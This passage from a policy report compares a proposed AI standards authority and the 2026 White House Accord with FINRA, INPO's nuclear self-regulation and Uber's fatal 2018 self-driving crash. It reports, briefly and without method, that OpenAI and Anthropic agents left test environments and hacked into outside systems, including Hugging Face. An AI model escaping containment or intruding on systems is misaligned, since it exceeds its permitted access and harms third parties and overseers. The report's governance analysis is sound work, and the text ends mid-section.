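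FINRA can fine a member that skips a compulsory check. The firm cannot escape by resigning, and the SEC can act if FINRA is too lenient. The nuclear industry's own inspection body also works alongside a government regulator, which can shut down a plant. A developer that skipped a safety test, however, could leave the new AI authority. The authority might gain some influence if insurers or large customers required membership, but they have not said they will.

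Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's account, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator but dropped it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The lack of a regulator is therefore partly due to politics, not only to the companies' wishes.

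Supervision does not guarantee good enforcement. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that several sources had warned FINRA staff about Allen Stanford's investment fraud years before it collapsed. But the SEC and Congress could demand an explanation from FINRA, whereas nobody would have the right to demand one from the new authority.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They include the two companies whose chief executives had opposed a regulator.

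*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should do the same. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and see that managers fix the problems.

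This closely resembles the three lines of defence. If the companies follow it, directors would hear about problems from people other than the managers in charge of a launch. Relying on those managers for this information has been a weakness at several developers.

The Accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

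| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

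Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some companies have much less to change than others. OpenAI already has a board committee that can halt releases. It might also count its embedded assessors as outside evaluators, although they examine particular models and monitors rather than OpenAI's controls as a whole. SpaceX could have more to change, since xAI's 2025 framework identified no oversight body.

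All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new legal duties and no penalty for missing a deadline, though it acknowledges that the measures may eventually become law.

State law could make parts of the Accord enforceable sooner. A company that copied the Accord's measures into its SB 53 framework would have to follow them. Even a company that didn't could break California's rule against misleading statements if it announced that an auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had serious doubts.

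The Accord also leaves out measures that legislators elsewhere want. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of independent verification, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous systems. The Accord addresses independent verification on a voluntary basis, and gives nobody outside the companies the power to stop a system.

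### Could incumbents write the rules against rivals?

Companies that write their own industry's rules can use them to keep competitors out. In 1980, American steel companies recruited more than 200 new members for a meeting of a fire safety association, and their votes narrowly defeated a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The companies presented the proposal as a safety question. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law.

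A standards authority founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could affect developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, in a similar way. For example, it might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. That would be a reasonable precaution for a dangerous model, but no developer of open models could comply. 李 reported that some people in the industry already feared such barriers.

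One way to protect small companies is to exempt them from the rules. SB 53 does this with its revenue threshold, and the EU Code allows simpler compliance for small firms. The planned authority would also exempt most open developers at first, but they might then have no say in standards that later apply to them. A board on which the founding companies lack a majority, and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry, would be better protection.

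Incumbents may be just as likely to write rules that are too easy for themselves as rules that exclude rivals. Outsiders would find lenient rules harder to notice, because no excluded rival would have a reason to complain.

### Would paid auditors be lenient?

An auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported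 more honestly, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The problem is probably worse in AI, because judging whether a model could escape its developer's control is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and a lenient auditor can always claim to have made a reasonable judgement.

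The remedy could carry over fairly well. The Standards Authority could collect fees from its members, assign an auditor to each and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. There are few qualified auditors, so assigning them purely at random may be impractical. Companies could reasonably reject an auditor with ties to a competitor, but they do not need to choose the auditor themselves.

An assessor that refuses payment, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on companies for access. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than a different source of funding would.

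### Could cooperation break antitrust law?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

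The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can publicly express the same opinion, and companies can act alike, without having agreed on anything. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model will be hard to use as evidence against the other three unless they also delayed theirs. A joint promise to delay would be an agreement, and of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, because competitors would be agreeing to supply less of a product.

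Agreeing on how to test a model or report an incident is much safer, because each company can still decide what to sell and when. The danger grows if a standards body starts to decide who may release a model.

Government supervision can also protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In 1963, the Supreme Court let an antitrust case proceed against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a broker without telling him why. No agency had the power to review that decision. In 1975, the court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. The Standards Authority would give up this defence by launching without a government supervisor.

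Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems sensible because regulators could use it to tell companies that they may share details of a dangerous flaw immediately but should not discuss launch dates. Agreements that went further would still be subject to antitrust law.

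### Will the rules keep up?

Some common rules are already becoming outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about five to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The rule would then burden many smaller companies as well.

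The Code and SB 53 partly avoid this by requiring companies to revise their own frameworks. California's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature has to adopt them. The Code's drafters proposed a review about every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases. AI changes a lot in two years, but more frequent revisions would leave companies little time to learn whether a rule worked.

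The Code's flexible standard for a framework, "state of the art", changes as the field does, but it also lets companies define good practice by what they already do. This is less of a problem for duties that do not depend on a particular technology, such as reporting an incident within five days.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The first serious test of the European rules may be close. On 4 December, *Reuters*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked into other systems. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

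The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

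It is unclear whether these powers cover the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the exemption would be harder to claim for that model if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU.

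The Code commits signatories to manage risk during development as well, but a voluntary code cannot easily extend the law behind it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not penalise a company for a test that let its agents break into someone else's servers, even though it could recall a model that European customers use safely.

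## Uber's self-driving test programme, 2018

Developers of self-driving cars also test unfinished systems that can harm people outside the company, because testing eventually has to move to public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

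The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the car's software, the person in the driver's seat and how Uber organised its testing.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

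The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. It gave the operator no warning when the wait began. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid a collision, and in that situation Uber had designed it only to give an alert and slow down gradually.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

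### How one person became the last safeguard

Uber's self-driving unit grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, it had a team for the cars' technical safety but no department or manager for operational safety, which covers how staff run tests on the road. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also handled operational safety, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for judging whether it was safe to run them.

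The unit had no formal safety plan either. It relied on Uber's corporate values, one of which read, "We make bold bets. Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." This advice might suit a food delivery app better than road tests, which put other road users at risk without their agreement. Without a plan or a safety manager, nobody had the job of working out how separate decisions about the tests would combine.

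One of those decisions was to reduce the crew of each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber removed the second employee, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had both jobs and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The operator of the car that hit Herzberg had no colleague beside her who could have spotted Herzberg or told her to put her phone away.

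Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, since it never used the brakes' full force and did not brake hard when that would only soften an impact.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed track, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

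With no second operator and weaker braking, Uber needed to be sure the remaining operator was paying attention. It had cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. After finding that many violations in so few checks, Uber should have checked more often.

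The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award at the end of 2017. On the night of the crash she spent about a third of the trip looking down, once for 26 seconds straight. A supervisor who saw a few minutes of this would have had grounds to take her off the road.

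Uber was similarly lax about other written rules. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, so the missed tests did not contribute to Herzberg's death, but they suggest that the unit mostly did not enforce its rules.

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. It trained operators for this situation with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company was therefore relying on human operators to handle a common hazard that its software could not predict.

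People supervising an automated system that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. The task is probably most dangerous when the system works well enough to seem trustworthy but still needs someone to watch it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an operator had good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

Commercial pressure may have influenced these choices. The *New York Times* reported days after the crash that Uber had hoped to start a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In December 2018, *The Information* reported that a manager in the unit had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that its cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The NTSB did not list commercial pressure as a cause, but Uber said it used one operator per car so that it could run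 more cars.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

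Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, called these conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB agreed that people are poor monitors of automation and still put the operator first among the causes. The objection is good, but it does not fully excuse the operator, because she deliberately broke a rule she knew rather than simply letting her attention drift.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, emphasised the company's failings more than the agency did in its formal wording. He called the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). All six of the NTSB's recommendations were about how organisations should manage or supervise testing.

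Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. None of the managers who removed the second operator or left the recordings unwatched faced charges. Uber's arrangements had made the operator, an hourly worker, the last safeguard, and she also bore most of the blame for the crash.

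### Arizona's rules and the voluntary federal reports

Uber did not need a permit to test its cars in Arizona. The only rule about operating the automated system in the governor's 2015 executive order was that someone inside or outside the car should be able to direct it if necessary. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But the state had not changed its requirements by November 2019, so any other developer could have tested in the same way.

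Pennsylvania responded more usefully. In July 2018 it published guidance that asked developers for a safety plan and, for testing above 25 mph, either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. The process was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before granting a permit.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles. It had invited developers to publish safety self-assessments on 12 subjects, but it neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had published one, while California alone had approved 62 testing permits. An NTSB investigator said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Uber published its own in November 2018,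 more than seven months after the crash.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information. It could refuse because the Transportation Department has to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but does not have to adopt them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*.

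NHTSA faced a real difficulty, and so does anyone evaluating AI companies' safety frameworks. But Pennsylvania's officials questioned developers' plans without an agreed measure of safety. A reviewer who had seen Uber's plans in 2017 could have asked what would stop the car if its only operator looked away.

Federal rules have developed slowly since then. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, a requirement that did not depend on measuring how safe a car was. But the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the voluntary assessments as having very limited benefit. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than eight years after Herzberg's death, the federal government was working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on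 the road.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review of its safety culture alongside its own. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with very different arrangements:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On at all times |
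| Uber's emergency braking | One-second wait, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No wait, and hard braking even if it only softens the impact |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Monitoring of operators | Occasional review of recordings | An alarm if the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift |
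| Operational safety | Part of the head of operations' job | A team within a separate safety department |

After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's brakes compatible with its own system by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo to decide which system's commands took priority. This took less than nine months, so Uber could probably have solved the problem before the crash if someone had insisted. Uber also began allowing any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

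The company also began to build a safety management system based on those used in aviation. Under such a system, a near-miss caused by a distracted operator should lead someone to check the other operators. Uber had previously treated each phone violation as an individual disciplinary matter. In May 2019 the NTSB described Uber's new system as in its infancy, and Uber expected to need four or five years to complete it.

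Some evidence suggests the changes helped. Uber ran the September 2018 version of its software through a simulation of the crash. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber conducted this test itself, and the result doesn't show whether the company's management improved.

The NTSB later rated Uber's response to its recommendation on the safety management system "Exceeds Recommended Action". Aurora, which bought the self-driving unit, says this rating is rare. The rating is good evidence that Uber took the work seriously, but it does not measure how many crashes the system prevented. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit, well before it expected to finish the system, and slow trips around a one-mile loop could not be meaningfully compared with the earlier testing.

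### Standards for automated vehicles

One relevant standard already existed. In 2015 SAE International, an engineering association, had published J3018, a guide to testing automated vehicles on public roads that covered the training and oversight of operators. Following it was voluntary. The crash therefore cannot be blamed entirely on a lack of guidance, although more and better guidance followed:

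- In November 2019, an SAE industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published advice on choosing, training and overseeing test drivers. In 2021 it published a guide to safety management systems for testing.
- UL 4600, from the safety organisation UL, appeared in April 2020. It asks a developer for a safety case covering the vehicle, how people interact with it and how the company learns from failures. It is mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it offers less help with test operators.
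- SAE revised J3018 in December 2020.
- ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Uber's software had exactly this flaw, because nothing had to break for it to misjudge a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

These standards give a careful company a good starting point and a regulator something to refer to, but a company in a hurry can still ignore them. Sumwalt told other developers, "You do not have to have the crash first", and urged them to build safety management systems without waiting for rules, Transport Topics reported.

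### Cruise and the missing facts

By 2023 the industry had more formal processes and closer supervision. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits and had to report crashes to NHTSA. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

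Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reported in January 2024. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the following day, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it. They intended to rely on a video of the crash to show what had happened, but internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole recording clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the first collision.

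The reviewers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. They did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. As the client, Cruise had an interest in that conclusion, but the report was still damaging.

The information had already reached senior people, so better internal reporting would not have solved this problem. They needed to pass it on even though it made the company look bad. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and the chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

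### How this compares with AI development

Like Uber in 2018, frontier AI developers test unfinished systems under commercial pressure and largely decide for themselves what to tell the public. In its 2026 hacking tests, OpenAI switched off some of its models' usual safeguards, much as Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Both companies had a legitimate technical reason, but neither made sure that the remaining safeguards could make up for the ones it had switched off.

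A fatal car crash is much harder to overlook than a failure in an AI test. Police reached the scene in Tempe within six minutes, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The cause of a crash is also easier to study. Engineers could replay the same few seconds with different brakes or newer software, whereas a test involving hundreds of communicating agents may go differently each time.

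The NTSB could demand evidence and choose its own questions, unlike the researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate its agents. It still relied on Uber's expertise, and the head of system safety at Uber's self-driving unit joined the group that gathered facts about the unit's operations. But the NTSB wrote the conclusions and published much of the evidence. It does not assign legal blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to be defensive.

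The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. Uber acted on the one it received, while NHTSA was free to turn down the two that would have affected every developer.

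## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: an industry that inspects itself

In 1979, American nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island, their worst accident, by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This non-profit organisation inspects their plants, rates them and presses the weak ones to improve. It has no legal power over the utilities. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

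### The accident and the warning that went nowhere

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Because of another instrument's reading, they wrongly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

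President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It placed only part of the blame on the operators. Their training had prepared them for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents, their emergency procedures were confusing, and the utility's managers lacked the expertise to run the plant properly.

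Operators had also made the same mistake before. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer saw how dangerous the mistake could be at full power. More than a year before Three Mile Island, he urged his colleagues to send clear instructions to every plant with that design, but they never sent any. The NRC also knew about the Davis-Besse event but did not pass on the lesson.

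Utility executives began planning a joint safety organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within weeks of the accident, months before the Kemeny Commission reported. One of INPO's founders later told the NRC that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". The commission took a similar view and wanted utilities to hold one another to higher standards than the law required.

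### How INPO inspects and compares plants

INPO starts from written standards, called performance objectives and criteria, which it develops with its members. They cover subjects such as operations, maintenance and training, and often go further than the law. For example, the NRC allows a reactor to run with a few slightly leaking fuel rods, but in 2005 the utilities set themselves a goal of having none, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

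INPO teams visit each plant about every two years. In 2007 a typical team had 15 to 20 members, including operators and other specialists from rival utilities. They watched people at work and put control room crews through simulated emergencies. Utilities lend INPO hundreds of employees a year for short assignments, and others work there for 18 to 24 months. These employees know from their own jobs where problems are easy to miss, and they take useful ideas back to their utilities.

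After a visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). The utility's chief executive hears the result in person. The utility must then commit to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. The ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop at which INPO gave chief executives an assessment of each of their plants.

INPO also uses chief executives' concern for their reputations. It gathers them every year, and in the 1980s its president showed them each utility's latest ratings by name. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Jim von Suskil, a vice president at the power company NRG Energy, said the executives are "really challenged by their peers". Between visits, staff can compare their plant's data with the rest of the industry through INPO's digital platform, according to the American Nuclear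 Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

Poor results also cost utilities money, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, and the results affect what members pay. If a utility refuses to correct a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance much harder to get, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

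The last part of the system addresses the kind of failure that followed the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. Members must report incidents and equipment faults to INPO, which analyses them and alerts the other members. In 2007 they were sending more than 2,000 reports a year, typically within 50 days of an event. When one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect their own generators before they failed. Every plant must act on INPO's most important recommendations, and visiting teams check that it has.

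INPO's methods differ from the NRC's in several ways:

| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Federal regulations | Industry standards that often go beyond them |
| Inspectors | Government staff, some of them based at the plants | INPO staff and people from other utilities |
| Results | Mostly public | Confidential |
| Strongest penalty | Shutting down the plant | Suspending the utility's membership |

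The most debatable part of this arrangement is that INPO keeps its reports confidential. INPO told Congress's auditors that if it published them, utilities would become defensive and aim to meet the legal minimum instead of looking for weaknesses. This is plausible, because an engineer will more readily admit a mistake to a visiting colleague than to a newspaper. But people who live near a plant cannot find out whether other utilities consider it badly run.

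INPO's secrecy also limited what the regulator told the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. However, the NRC's inspectors are allowed to read INPO's evaluations at the plants, and INPO must make sure that the NRC hears about any breach that the law requires a utility to report. An AI standards body could copy both safeguards even if it kept its inspection reports private.

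### Peach Bottom: pressure on a company's leaders

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a test of what INPO could do when a utility did not act on its criticism. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant in the first half of the 1980s and raised its concerns with senior executives. The executives promised improvements, but the plant's problems continued.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The company could not restart its two idle reactors until it had satisfied the NRC.

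INPO then became much more effective. It judged the company's recovery plan inadequate because the plan concentrated on the control room and did too little about the managers at headquarters who had let standards slip. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company in a letter that the affair was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's chairman and president both left within months. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

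INPO's main contribution was its diagnosis that the trouble started higher up in the company than the operators, which people who had run utilities could say with authority. The NRC had evidence of misconduct by operators and could easily have accepted new operators and stricter rules as the remedy. But INPO had been warning the company for years, and the company's leaders changed course only after the government had closed their plant.

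### Davis-Besse: what the inspectors missed

Davis-Besse had another serious failure in June 1985, when faulty equipment and operator errors cut off the water supply to its steam generators. The NRC had recommended an additional pump in 1979 but gave the utility time to consider alternatives. An NRC team had also inspected the plant in the summer of 1984, but it concentrated on management controls and missed how much equipment could fail. The NRC then switched to inspections that followed a safety system from its design to the hardware. Auditors who mainly check an AI developer's procedures could likewise miss faults in the safeguards themselves.

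In March 2002, workers at the same plant found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

There had been signs of trouble for years. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid and had not cleaned all of them off, and filters in the building kept clogging with rust. INPO's teams came about every two years, so they had presumably visited while the damage was growing. The NRC also missed the damage. In late 2001 it was worried about cracks in reactors of this type and wanted prompt inspections, but it let Davis-Besse run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost of a shutdown to the owner had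 influenced this decision.

Two sets of inspectors therefore protect a plant less than they seem to if both rely on what its staff choose to investigate. Davis-Besse had the standards, the visits and the shared warnings, but its staff had grown used to the deposits. This is a much clearer case of the normalisation of deviance than the Hugging Face incident, because the same organisation saw the same signs repeatedly and kept the reactor running.

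Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. INPO sent every American plant a report on the failures of safety culture behind the damage there and told managers to study the case. It also told plants to investigate any abnormal condition they could not readily explain. In 2003 it began specialised visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion.

### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

Plants perform much better than they did when INPO was new. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

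The improvement has lasted. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* puts the median for a similar measure of output above 93% at the end of 2024. The NRC gave 90 of 95 reactors its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Utilities replaced worn steam generators, which INPO acknowledges helped. NucNet's *Plant Operation* attributes part of the rise in output to shorter stops for refuelling and maintenance. Some weak plants have closed, which raises the fleet's average.

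Output is also only an indirect measure of safety. Davis-Besse was producing electricity while its reactor lid corroded, and a plant that stops to investigate a strange leak will produce less that year. Automatic shutdowns are a better measure because each one means something has gone wrong, but they are still a poor measure of the chance of a rare disaster.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) provides better evidence that INPO made a difference. It draws on well over 100 interviews to trace how INPO changed the way utilities ran their plants after Three Mile Island. Interviews can reveal why a chief executive finally replaced a plant manager, but not how much of the fall in shutdowns resulted from such decisions. INPO probably helped considerably, but the size of its effect is unknown.

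INPO has not solved every problem either. Shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities introduced several measures to reverse the trend. INPO also says the industry is struggling to reach its goal of halving serious events caused by equipment and by operations, maintenance and engineering work.

### Would an INPO for AI work?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary safety bodies could play an important part in governing frontier AI. Rees's account suggests that three features of the nuclear industry helped INPO: utilities shared the consequences of any accident, they competed little with one another, and a government regulator backed INPO. AI developers have each of these to a lesser degree.

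#### A shared fate

An accident at one plant could ruin every utility, which is the idea behind the title of Rees's book. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had to shut down for changes. Utilities were also financially liable for each other, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if a major accident anywhere in the country costs more than the private insurance covers. This gave operators a reason to monitor each other, as Reddy points out in an essay on AI insurance. But the rule was in force before 1979, and utilities started monitoring each other only after the accident.

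A catastrophe caused by one company's AI model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. Smaller disasters have not had this effect so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors four months after the Hugging Face break-in, despite having disclosed similar break-ins. Customers who lose trust in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google the same day, so one developer's accident may even benefit its competitors. Legislators could give developers more of a stake in each other's safety by making them pay into a common fund for damage that exceeds a company's own insurance.

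#### Little competition

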